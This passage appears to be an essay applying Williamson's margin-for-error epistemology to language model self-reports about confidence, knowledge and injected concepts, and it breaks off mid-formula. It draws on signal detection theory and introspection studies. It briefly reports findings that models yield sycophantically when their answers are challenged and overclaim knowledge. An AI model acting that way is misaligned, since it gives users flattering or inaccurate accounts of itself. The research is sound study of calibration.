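# Margin-for-error predictions for language model reports about their own internal states

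## Margins for error and what a language model can report

According to margin-for-error principles in epistemology, the study of knowledge, a person can know that a condition holds only if the case is some distance from the boundary where the condition stops holding. These principles concern conditions that vary by degree, such as being tall, being in pain or feeling cold. For example, someone looking at a distant crowd of five thousand can know that it holds more than a thousand people. If the crowd held only 1,001, the same belief would be true but would not be knowledge, because the crowd would look the same with two fewer people, and the belief would then be false.

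The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the principle its best-known use in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), where he applied it to people's knowledge of their own minds. Language models also produce self-reports, such as statements that they are sure of an answer or that a task is beyond them. If Williamson is right about people, and if models resemble people in the respect his argument depends on, a model's self-reports should be hardest to trust when the state being reported is close to a boundary.

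### The warming morning

Williamson argues against the idea that some conditions are luminous. A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds of you, you are in a position to know that it does. Selim Berker, in *Luminosity Regained* (2008), explains "in a position to know" as meaning that someone who does not yet know that the condition holds could come to know it just by reflecting carefully. Pain and feeling cold seem like good candidates. In an earlier essay, *Cognitive homelessness*, Williamson describes a constant temptation to suppose that there is some realm in which nothing is hidden from us, and gives Descartes's view of his own mind as an example.

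The argument runs on a story, which Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, calls Cold Morning. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends closely to whether she feels cold, so that whenever she is in a position to know it, she does know it. Now cut the morning into milliseconds (some twenty million of them, if dawn comes at six). Her feelings change so little from one to the next that she is aware of no difference. Four premises follow, and they cannot all be true:

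1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn. By luminosity she knows that she feels cold, so by the margin premise she still feels cold one millisecond later. Repeating this reasoning twenty million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But in the story she feels cold at dawn and does not feel cold at noon, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

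This argument can look like the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, reports Williamson's reply that the word "knows" appears only in the first half of the margin premise, so the premise's instances do not link up by themselves. Luminosity connects them by taking us from feeling cold back to knowing that we feel cold. Without luminosity, the margin premise leads to no absurdity.

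The same argument applies to any condition that can fade by small enough steps. Berker's list of such conditions includes being in pain, having a certain belief, two words meaning the same to a speaker, and it being rational to believe something. Only trivial conditions, such as existing, might be exempt. But the conclusion is more modest than it sounds because, as Weatherson notes, the counterexamples to luminosity are always borderline cases. When the woman is shivering at dawn, she knows that she feels cold.

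### Safety, and the margin in symbols

Support for the margin premise comes from a requirement that epistemologists call safety, under which a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* quotes Williamson's version, on which someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". In an example from Bertrand Russell, a clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago with its hands at twelve, and someone who glances at it now correctly believes that it is noon. That person does not know that it is noon, because a glance a few minutes earlier would have produced the same belief, which would then have been false.

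Safety is hard to measure because Williamson offers no test of which cases count as similar that works without prior judgements about who knows what. The theory therefore fixes neither the width of the margin nor an error rate. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) treats safety as modal rather than probabilistic, so it depends on whether a close case of error exists, not on how probable error is. Predicting actual mistakes from a lack of knowledge therefore takes a further step.

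The margin exists because we can detect large differences but not small ones. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson imagines a long line of people standing some way off in order of height. Nobody can see a difference between neighbours, but anyone can see that the first person is much taller than the last.

In symbols, let *x* be the quantity that decides whether the condition holds, for instance how cold the woman feels. Let *c* be the boundary, so that the condition holds when *x* ≥ *c*, and let *m* be the margin for error. Write K(*p*) for "she knows that *p*". To know that the condition holds, it must hold at every value within *m* of the actual one. The lowest of those values is *x* − *m*, so *x* − *m* must be at least *c*:

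K(*x* ≥ *c*) → *x* ≥ *c* + *m*

The same reasoning on the other side of the boundary gives:

K(*x* < *c*) → *x* < *c* − *m*

When *x* lies between *c* and *c* + *m*, the woman feels cold. If she believes that she does, her belief is true but too close to being false to count as knowledge. The margin premise holds from one moment to the next because *x* changes by far less than *m* in each millisecond of the morning.

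Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, applies the margin-for-error principle to someone looking from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. If her margin is five minutes and the hand points to four o'clock, the most she knows is that it points somewhere between 3.55 and 4.05. But she cannot know that she knows this, because for all she knows the hand is at 4.01, in which case the most she would know is that it is between 3.56 and 4.06. If the possible positions are a minute apart, eleven remain open to her, and she knows that the hand is between 3.55 and 4.05 in only one of them. So the probability on her evidence that she knows this is one in eleven, even though she does know it.

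If the margin is a fixed distance *m* along a line, the same reasoning implies that a case must be at least *m* from the boundary for someone to know, and at least 2*m* for her to know that she knows. Williamson points out that people are normally unsure how wide their margin is, and that the exact figures depend on how one models that uncertainty. On fairly mild assumptions, though, the probability, on the viewer's evidence, that she knows what she in fact knows is still no higher than about one half.

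### Can the feeling and the belief come apart?

Berker's objection relies on the margin premise requiring more than safety does. Safety requires only that the woman have no false belief in similar cases, while the margin premise requires that the condition still hold in those cases, even if she would not believe that it did. Suppose she stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold. She then has no false belief all morning, and her last true belief may be as safe as her first. Defenders of luminosity will find this natural, since many of them hold the view because they think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold occur together. Weatherson describes one way this could happen, in which a single brain state is both the feeling and the belief.

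Williamson has a second version of the argument for such opponents, which uses degrees of confidence. A millisecond after the feeling stops, the woman is almost as confident as before, but her confidence is now misplaced. Williamson argues that her confidence a moment earlier was therefore not reliable enough for knowledge. Berker replies with an imaginary unit of felt cold, the "freezon". The woman's feeling falls from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, her confidence falls in exact step with it, and she stops believing she is cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. Berker thinks it absurd to call her unreliable. A warning light that turns red above a certain temperature also takes some time to change colour, and people are right to rely on such lights.

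Srinivasan defends the margin premise by claiming that people tend to hold the same beliefs about very similar cases. Someone who sees a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles will tend to believe the same of a jar of 999. If beliefs about one's own feelings behave like this, then even a woman who happens to stop believing she has a feeling exactly when it ends could easily have believed it a millisecond longer, which makes her last true belief unsafe. Srinivasan responds to opponents who tie the feeling to the belief with the case of Henrietta, who watches a full glass drain. Henrietta counts as believing something once her confidence reaches 80 per cent, and she reaches 80 per cent about "the glass is at least half empty" exactly when it becomes true. A moment earlier, when it was still false, she was 79 per cent confident of it. Someone that confident has some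 tendency to act on the claim, so Srinivasan doubts that Henrietta knows it the moment it becomes true.

People may have different intuitions about Henrietta, and Berker's warning light example still has some force. Srinivasan concedes that the condition would be luminous for Henrietta if her confidence jumped from 0 to 80 per cent exactly at the halfway mark. The margin premise therefore depends on the empirical claim that confidence changes gradually across the boundary in creatures like us. Language models are not obviously creatures like us, so this claim has to be tested for them.

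### How a language model produces a report

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for applying them to text. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict text and then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The weights don't change in ordinary use, so conversations differ only in the input text and the randomness in choosing the output.

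A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "she" can include information about who "she" refers to. It also transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it received, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and researchers usually mean these when they speak of a model's internal state.

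Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add to it too. In concept injection, researchers add a vector that represents a known concept and ask the model what it notices. In one example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the concept was text in capital letters.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. A standard formula turns a logit *z* into a probability:

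P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. A program then samples the next token, meaning that it draws one at random with these probabilities. A low temperature favours the top-scoring token more heavily, and at temperature 0 the program always picks it. The program adds the new token to the text and repeats the process, so a model produces even a one-sentence report one token at a time. Many current models also write pages of working before they answer, and the answer can draw on that text.

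Suppose a user asks whether the model knows the date of some battle, and "Yes" and "No" are the only serious candidates for the next token. If *d* is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/T)), where T is the temperature. At temperature 1, the model answers "Yes" 95 per cent of the time when *d* is 3 and 55 per cent of the time when *d* is 0.2. At temperature 0, it answers "Yes" in both cases, so the user can't tell the comfortable case from the marginal one. Lindsey used temperature 0 for illustrative transcripts and temperature 1 for comparisons over many trials.

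This bears on Srinivasan's concession. For the state to be luminous in the way she allows, the logit difference itself would have to jump exactly where the condition begins to hold. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the logits instead vary continuously with the activations. (Models that route tokens to different sub-networks are a partial exception.) The printed word at temperature 0 does jump from "No" to "Yes" as *d* passes zero, but like Henrietta's step from 79 to 80 per cent, this is not the kind of jump required. Training can still make a network respond very steeply, so how gradual the change is in practice has to be measured.

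Berker's tie between state and belief looks doubtful for models as well. A good deal of computation lies between an internal state and a sentence about it, and information can be lost in the process. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested this in 21 open models and found that their answers did not show introspection. Grammar was one of the test areas because researchers can measure directly what a model has learned about it and compare that with what the model answers when asked.

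Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three categories of information that such comparisons can conflate. The first is information a system contains, meaning that someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it. The second is information the system uses when it keeps or abandons a conclusion. The third is information available to its self-assessment, which shapes its judgements about whether its conclusions are justified. A model might keep correct answers because of signals that never influence its statements about those answers.

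A self-report can be correct without depending on the state it describes. Lindsey therefore requires grounding, which means that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may have learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its own workings. Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report internally, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. A margin for error only makes sense for reports with at least some grounding, because moving the state further from the boundary cannot make a report more reliable if the report does not depend on the state.

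Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's reasoning breaks down where the relevant quantity has the same value in all the close cases, because there may then be no close case in which the condition fails. Reports about a model's stored knowledge still have neighbouring cases, even though the model's weights are the same on every run. These include rewordings of the question, fresh random draws and other questions of almost the same difficulty. Berker mentions in a footnote that Williamson at one point lets beliefs in neighbouring propositions count towards safety, and that reading seems to suit models best. On that reading, a model's claim to know the date of an obscure battle is unsafe if the model would also have falsely claimed to know the date of a slightly more obscure one.

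### Five kinds of self-report

The self-reports at issue all concern conditions that hold or fail according to some quantity, and each has its own boundary.

| Self-report | Example | Quantity that varies | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "I am at least 80 per cent sure" | The chance that the answer is right | Where that chance drops below the stated level |
| Knowledge | "I know who wrote this" | How dependably the model gives the right answer across rewordings and repeated draws | Where the model goes from knowing the answer to not knowing it |
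| Predicted success | "I can fix this bug" | The model's success rate on tasks of that difficulty | Where success stops being more likely than failure |
| Abstention | Declining to answer | The chance that an answer would be right | Where answering stops being worth the risk |
| Injected concept | "I notice a thought about the sea" | Injection strength, the multiplier that sets the size of the added vector | Zero strength, where there is no injection |

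The boundary for confidence depends on the wording, since "fairly sure" and "certain" set different levels. When a question has only two candidate answers, the model also has a natural internal boundary at a logit difference of zero, where the more probable answer changes.

When the condition is that the model knows the answer, the margin principle concerns whether the model can know that it knows. Like the viewer of the clock, a model could be reliable enough about a fact to know it, but too close to the boundary between knowing and not knowing to know that it knows.

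Abstention is more an act than a statement, but it implies a self-report, roughly that an answer would be too likely to be wrong. The boundary between answering and abstaining depends on the penalty for mistakes, so changing the penalty moves the boundary even if nothing inside the model changes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and silence earns nothing, answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is one half if a mistake loses one point and three quarters if it loses three.

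Injected concepts are the one case in which researchers set *x* themselves and so know exactly how far it is from the boundary. A control trial, in which the experimenter injects nothing, is right at the boundary. A model that reports no injection on such a trial is correct, but on the margin principle it cannot know that the injection strength was zero, because a faint enough injection would have left its activations almost unchanged.

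## What the principle predicts about where reports go wrong

The margin-for-error principle implies that someone close to a boundary does not know which side of it they are on. That person may still believe the truth, or have no belief about it, so the principle alone does not predict any false reports. Predicting them requires a further premise about how models produce reports, and that premise could be false for some models even if Williamson is right about knowledge.

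### True reports that fall short of knowledge

Giovanni Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, argues that one can accept Williamson's conclusion and still hold that beliefs about one's own mind are mostly or even always right. Merlo divides the traditional idea of privileged access into authority, the claim that our beliefs about our own minds are sound, and availability, the claim that our mental states are there for us to know. The argument against luminosity threatens only availability. At some moment in the slowly warming morning, the woman feels cold without being in a position to know it, but the argument doesn't imply that she has a false belief at that moment. She may suspend judgement because she feels too warm to believe that she is cold and too cold to believe that she isn't. Merlo adds in a footnote that luminosity could fail even if every belief about one's own mind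 were guaranteed to be knowledge.

She can also report something else, such as that she feels barely cold. Merlo compares her to the owner of a weather station, who can know that the wind speed is between 12.3 and 12.5 mph when it is 12.43, but cannot know the exact figure. On this view, we lose precision by accepting Williamson's argument. If a condition is so specific that every case of it lies within the margin, we can almost never know that it holds. Numerical confidence reports look vulnerable to this problem. A claim to be exactly 83 per cent sure is false if the actual confidence is slightly higher or lower, while "more likely right than wrong" leaves plenty of room for error.

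If the woman does commit herself near the boundary, her belief can be true and still unsafe, like the belief of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. A model's reports near a boundary could likewise all be correct without any of them being knowledge, and an experimenter who only counted wrong answers would miss the problem.

### From missing knowledge to mistakes

A report will sometimes be wrong if it depends on a noisy reading of the state. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements about faint signals, starts from the same idea. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the observer receives the true evidence plus random noise and chooses according to whether the total is positive or negative.

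As before, let *x* be the quantity that decides whether the condition holds and *c* the boundary. The reporter has access only to a reading *r* = *x* + *ε*, where the noise *ε* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. It says yes when *r* reaches a criterion *k*. Take first a reporter whose criterion is in the right place, so that *k* = *c*, and a state in which the condition holds with distance *d* to spare, so that *x* = *c* + *d*. (Here *d* is a distance, not the logit difference.) The report is wrong when *r* falls below *c*, which happens when *ε* is less than −*d*. Hence:

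P(wrong report) = P(*ε* < −*d*) = Φ(−*d*/*σ*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. By symmetry, the same formula holds on the other side of the boundary. The error rate is 50 per cent at the boundary, 31 per cent half a *σ* away, 16 per cent at one *σ*, 2.3 per cent at two and 0.1 per cent at three. If states are spread evenly over all distances, 79 per cent of the errors fall within one *σ* of the boundary and 98 per cent within two.

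The formula does not fix the width of the margin *m* either, since the error rate never quite reaches zero. Someone who wants a working figure can choose a tolerable error rate and calculate the distance, which is about 1.6*σ* for 5 per cent and 2.3*σ* for 1 per cent. The noise premise does link errors to unsafe truths. Of a hundred reports made half a *σ* from the boundary, about 69 are true and 31 are false. The false reports are evidence that the true ones are unsafe, because the same state could easily have produced a reading on the wrong side.

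Merlo's suspended judgement also fits into this model. Suppose the reporter says yes only when the reading is at least 2*σ* above the boundary, says no only when it is at least 2*σ* below, and otherwise gives no answer. False reports at the boundary then fall from 50 per cent of cases to 2.3 per cent, but the reporter gives no answer in 95 per cent of cases. One *σ* from the boundary, it is wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases and gives no answer in 84 per cent. So if an experiment allows "not sure" as an answer, the reporter may choose it in cases near the boundary where a forced choice between yes and no would have produced mistakes.

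### Noise in a deterministic system

Kumaran and colleagues point out that irrelevant features of the input can act as noise for a language model, even at temperature 0, where the same input should always produce the same answer. In one of their tasks, models that accept images had to say which of two circles was larger, and the experimenters moved each circle at random by up to six pixels. A circle's position has no bearing on its size but does affect the logits, so the logits varied among pictures with the same difference in size.

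For a self-report, the irrelevant features include the wording of the question and the text around it. Even spelling can matter. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents from French questions. In one case Qwen3-14B still chose the right answer to a simple division problem after the first few edits and switched to a wrong one after a further edit. Hardware contributes too. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* reports (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*, 2026)

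 that small numerical differences between graphics processors could change the chosen answer when two options were nearly tied.

Sampling also adds noise. Sampling between two tokens gives the same probabilities as adding a random number from a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails) to the logit difference and choosing the token by the sign of the result. At temperature 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits.

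*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) gives an idea of the combined effect, using a language model that judges which of two answers is better. Rerunning the same set-up changed 43.4 per cent of the verdicts when the judge's preference was zero, 33.8 per cent at the next level up and 17.6 per cent at the one after. At the two highest levels, it changed 4.3 and 5.5 per cent. Although these are changes of verdict rather than errors, the curve has roughly the predicted shape. However, it levels off at about 5 per cent instead of continuing towards zero.

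Some irrelevant influences push every answer the same way. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added unrelated passages to yes-or-no questions about images and compared the model's preference for yes before and after, measured as a difference in log-probability. A preference of *p* before the addition became close to *ap* + *b* afterwards. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects an image contains, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The new preference is zero where the old one was about 1.9 (1.05/0.55), so a yes with a smaller lead than that tended to become a no. An irrelevant passage that appears in every trial shifts the criterion, while passages that differ from trial to trial also add noise, which widens *σ*.

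### Three error patterns

An error-distance curve plots the rate of wrong reports against the state's distance from the boundary. In the pattern of clustered errors, reports are often wrong near the boundary and rarely wrong far from it. The formula above predicts this pattern when the criterion is in the right place.

In the second pattern, a displaced boundary, the reports switch from no to yes at the wrong place. For any criterion *k*, the probability of a yes is Φ((*x* − *k*)/*σ*). If the criterion is 2*σ* too low, the model wrongly says yes in about 98 per cent of cases just below the true boundary, 50 per cent at 2*σ* below it and 16 per cent at 3*σ* below it. Above the boundary, it wrongly says no in at most 2.3 per cent of cases, so it would overclaim over a wide range and almost never underclaim.

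If a model has no access to a state, its report does not depend on that state, so errors do not become rarer with distance from the boundary. The last column of the table assumes a reporter that answers yes at random half the time.

| Position of the state | Errors with the criterion at the boundary | Errors with the criterion 2*σ* too low | Errors with missing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*σ* above | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 50% |
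| 1*σ* above | 16% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Just above | 50% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Just below | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 1*σ* below | 16% | 84% | 50% |
| 2*σ* below | 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 3*σ* below | 0.1% | 16% | 50% |

In the circle task, which tested judgements about pictures, the model's boundary was displaced. Qwen 2.5 7B was biased against answering that the lower circle was larger. It chose the lower circle half of the time only when that circle's radius was nearly 6 per cent greater, and when the circles were equal it chose the lower one on only about 12.5 per cent of trials. If the noise is normally distributed, the boundary was displaced by about 1.15*σ*.

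### Sensitivity and criterion

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these patterns. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a test of when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most questions, including many where it should not have.

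Signal detection theory starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is how often the reporter says yes when the condition holds, and the false positive rate *F* is how often it says yes when the condition does not hold. With *z* as the inverse of Φ:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion score = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average readings in the two kinds of case, in units of *σ*. A positive criterion score means that the reporter is biased towards saying no. A reporter with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false positive rate of 16 per cent has a d′ of 2 and a criterion score of 0. If it starts to require one *σ* more evidence before saying yes, its hit rate drops to 50 per cent and its false positive rate to 2.3 per cent. Its d′ is still 2, but its accuracy falls from 84 to 74 per cent if both kinds of case are equally common.

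In the noisy-threshold model, comparing cases at distance *d* above the boundary with cases at distance *d* below it gives a d′ of 2*d*/*σ*. Sensitivity therefore grows with distance. The margin prediction is about this growth, and a single d′ for a mixture of near and far cases hides it.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures sensitivity from a graded score, such as a logit difference or a stated confidence, and doesn't depend on where the criterion is set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the condition holds scores higher than a randomly chosen case where it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

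A graded score is especially useful when a model always gives the same answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, and the model said yes every time. Yet its logit difference was usually higher for the valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. The boundary was displaced so far that practically all the logit differences lay on the yes side of zero. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82 per cent.

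Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found something much closer to missing access. Ferrara altered the internal activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The pooled AUROC was 0.5007, no better than guessing. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, but its stated confidence separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647, so some information about the state was still reaching the output.

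Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards one answer cannot produce an AUROC below 0.5, because it affects all cases alike and so cannot put them in the wrong order. Laubrock found such reversals when open models judged whether German texts were written by people or AI. The models also changed their answers when the prompt stated a different proportion of AI texts, and most of the post-trained models changed them too much. A criterion measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

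### No false positives in a hundred trials

These measures have no finite value for perfect scores, because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a common remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total. But the corrected d′ depends on the number of trials, so no false positives in 1,000 trials gives a d′ about 0.7 higher than none in 100, with the same hit rate.

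According to Ferrara, Lindsey's concept injection experiments produced no false positives in a hundred control trials with production models. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in a hundred independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is 2.95 per cent, so the result only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3 per cent. That still allows many false alarms when injections are rare. If one conversation in a thousand contained an injection and the model detected every one, a false positive rate of 3 per cent would produce about thirty false alarms for each real injection.

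Control trials have an injection strength of zero, which is the boundary itself, so a reporter with its criterion at zero would say yes on half of them. In the noisy-threshold model, a false positive rate below 3 per cent requires a criterion at least 1.9*σ* above zero. The reporter will then miss most injections that move the reading by less than that, so the boundary in its reports will be higher than the true one.

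### What would count against clustering

The clearest evidence against the principle would be errors that are as common far from the boundary as near it. Dong and colleagues found something like this for judgements about physical situations. They asked 44 models questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it would bring things to normal. The rate of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1, and the median model accepted only about half of the helpful actions. If self-reports followed this pattern, distance from the boundary would offer little protection against error. However, the questions conveyed the size of a problem only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", so the score may not match any quantity that the models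 compute.

Errors across a long stretch on one side of the boundary would also count against clustering, since they would suggest a displaced criterion. If a model made no errors near the boundary under a forced choice, that would count against the noise premise but not the philosophical principle, because the true reports there might still be unsafe.

The test is fair only if distance is measured independently of the report. If the logit difference behind a report is also used to measure its distance from the boundary, answers will change most at small distances almost as a matter of arithmetic. *Behind Aggregate Scores* avoided this by measuring the strength of each preference in a third run, separate from the two it compared.

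Clustering is also a claim about error rates, so most errors may still occur far from the boundary if most cases are there. If 95 per cent of cases are 2*σ* from the boundary and 5 per cent are half a *σ* from it, the distant cases produce more errors in total, even though their error rate is less than a tenth as high. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern when they challenged the answers of eleven frontier models. The effect of a challenge was several times larger near a model's boundary, but items the model was certain of still accounted for about half of the total effect where the effect was greatest.

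Finding that errors cluster near the boundary would show that distance from it is a useful guide to when to trust a self-report. Any noisy instrument with a threshold, such as a smoke alarm, makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, so the finding would not show that Williamson is right about knowledge.

### Testing for unsafe truths

Slightly rewording a question can reveal reports that are true but unsafe. If a rewording flips a yes-or-no answer, it must have changed the logit difference by at least that difference's original size. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a more general version of this for image classifiers, without assuming anything about how the classifier works. So if a slight rewording flips an answer, the original answer was close to the boundary. Looking for flips also fits Williamson's idea of safety better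 than measuring an error rate does, because one false report in a close enough case is enough to make a true one unsafe.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, applied this kind of test to factual and mathematical questions. They checked that their paraphrases kept the original meaning and used deterministic decoding, so sampling could not explain the differences. Across 13 models, accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, yet up to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. GPT-3.5, for example, got 9.1 per cent of one set of factual questions right in their original wording and 7.1 per cent on average across the paraphrases, but its results on about 40 per cent of the questions varied with the wording. The researchers therefore report separately how often a model is right on every wording and how often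 on at least one. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more consistent.

Rewording a question can change a model's internal state as well as its report. A model may know a date when asked one way and not when asked another, in which case "I know" and "I don't know" are both correct. The experimenter therefore has to check the model's answer under each wording as well as its claim to know. A report that stays the same across wordings can also be false. The small model that accepted all 1,200 conclusions still said yes when Villuri and colleagues reversed the order of the options, and half of its answers were wrong.

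## Measuring a state's distance from a boundary

To plot an error-distance curve, we need to measure how far each state is from a boundary, which could be the state boundary or the report boundary. The state boundary is where the condition stops holding, such as where a model goes from knowing an answer to not knowing it. The report boundary is where the model's statement switches from "I know this" to "I don't". Suppose a model counts as knowing an answer if it gets the question right more than half the time, but claims to know it if it gets the question right more than a fifth of the time. Its state boundary is at 50 per cent and its report boundary is at 20 per cent, so its reports are wrong for the questions in between. The margin-for-error prediction concerns distance from the state boundary, but some of the easiest measures to collect give distance from the report boundary.

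### The share of correct answers

The most direct way to place a question is to ask it many times and count. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) gives the estimate as

p̂ = (1/*K*) Σₖ *r*ₖ

where *K* is the number of sampled answers and *r*ₖ is 1 if answer *k* is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, p̂ equals the model's true success rate. If a model knows what it gets right more often than not, the distance from the state boundary is p̂ − ½. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use this threshold with eight answers per question, and acknowledge that one half is a choice. They count a model as knowing a fact only if it passes on four versions of the question, two of which swap the subject and the answer.

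A model's success rate depends on the conditions under which it is tested. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), the base version of Llama-3-8B got 59.2 per cent of trivia questions right at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6 per cent at 2.0, with no change in its weights. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 could recall 62 per cent of the facts when it answered directly, and 84 per cent when facts it could recall only by thinking first were included. So a model's report "I know this" can be true only on the condition that it thinks before answering. The experimenter has to measure success under the conditions that the report is about.

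The share can also be low for something the model, in a sense, knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a correct answer that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts, although it could rank that answer above every wrong candidate.

Grading mistakes are another problem, and more sampling does not remove them. A hand check of 1,200 of Cacioli's automatic grades found that 30.1 per cent of right answers were marked wrong, while 1.3 per cent of wrong answers were marked right. If a grader marks three in ten right answers wrong, a true success rate of 70 per cent is measured as 49 per cent. A model that correctly claimed to know such answers would look overconfident, and the grading errors alone would shift the boundary on the curve.

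### The logit difference

If a question has two possible one-token answers, A and B, a single run is enough, because the model computes a score for both. Kumaran and colleagues use the difference

LD = ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)

where ℓ is the logit. Its sign gives the preferred answer and its size gives the lead. Because the lead fixes how often the model picks each answer at a given temperature, sampling ten answers to such a question is a rough way of reading the logit difference. Larger leads went with more accurate answers in their experiments, even among equally difficult pictures.

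A logit difference of zero marks the point where the model's answer changes, which may not be where the right answer changes. In the circle task, one model's answers switched well away from the point where the circles were equal, so the logit difference could be zero for a picture whose circles were far from equal. Logit differences are also hard to compare, and Kumaran and colleagues had to rescale them for each task before treating them as probabilities.

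Longer answers have no single pair of logits. Cacioli uses the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, but this measure has no natural zero. An unusual phrasing can also lower it even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. Outsiders can't see token probabilities for most commercial models.

### Distance from a probe's dividing plane

A probe gives a distance within the activations themselves. Training a simple probe produces a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation vector *x*, and a constant *b*. The probe classifies an activation by whether *w*·*x* + *b* is positive or negative. The points where this sum is zero form a flat dividing plane, and the distance from the plane is

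|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Without the division, doubling *w* and *b* would double the answer although the plane had not moved. With *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −10 and *x* = (4, 2), the sum is 10 and the length of *w* is 5, so the distance is 2.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, apply the formula to a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. They print the formula with an absolute value but treat negative distances as predictions of failure, so in practice they use the signed distance.

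The plane's position depends on the labels used in training. An and colleagues labelled each question by whether the model answered it correctly, and they note that lucky guesses make these labels noisy. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with knowledge, such as how famous the question's subject is. The units of distance vary between layers and models, as the units of logits do between models.

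The timing of the reading also matters. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight open models, and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9. The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Where ratings and readings were reliably related, readings taken after the question explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0 per cent for readings taken before it. A probe reading taken after the question is therefore a poor measure of the state the question was about.

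### The size and direction of an injected vector

In concept injection, the experimenter sets the distance. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replace an activation *h* with

*h* + *α*‖*h*‖*v*

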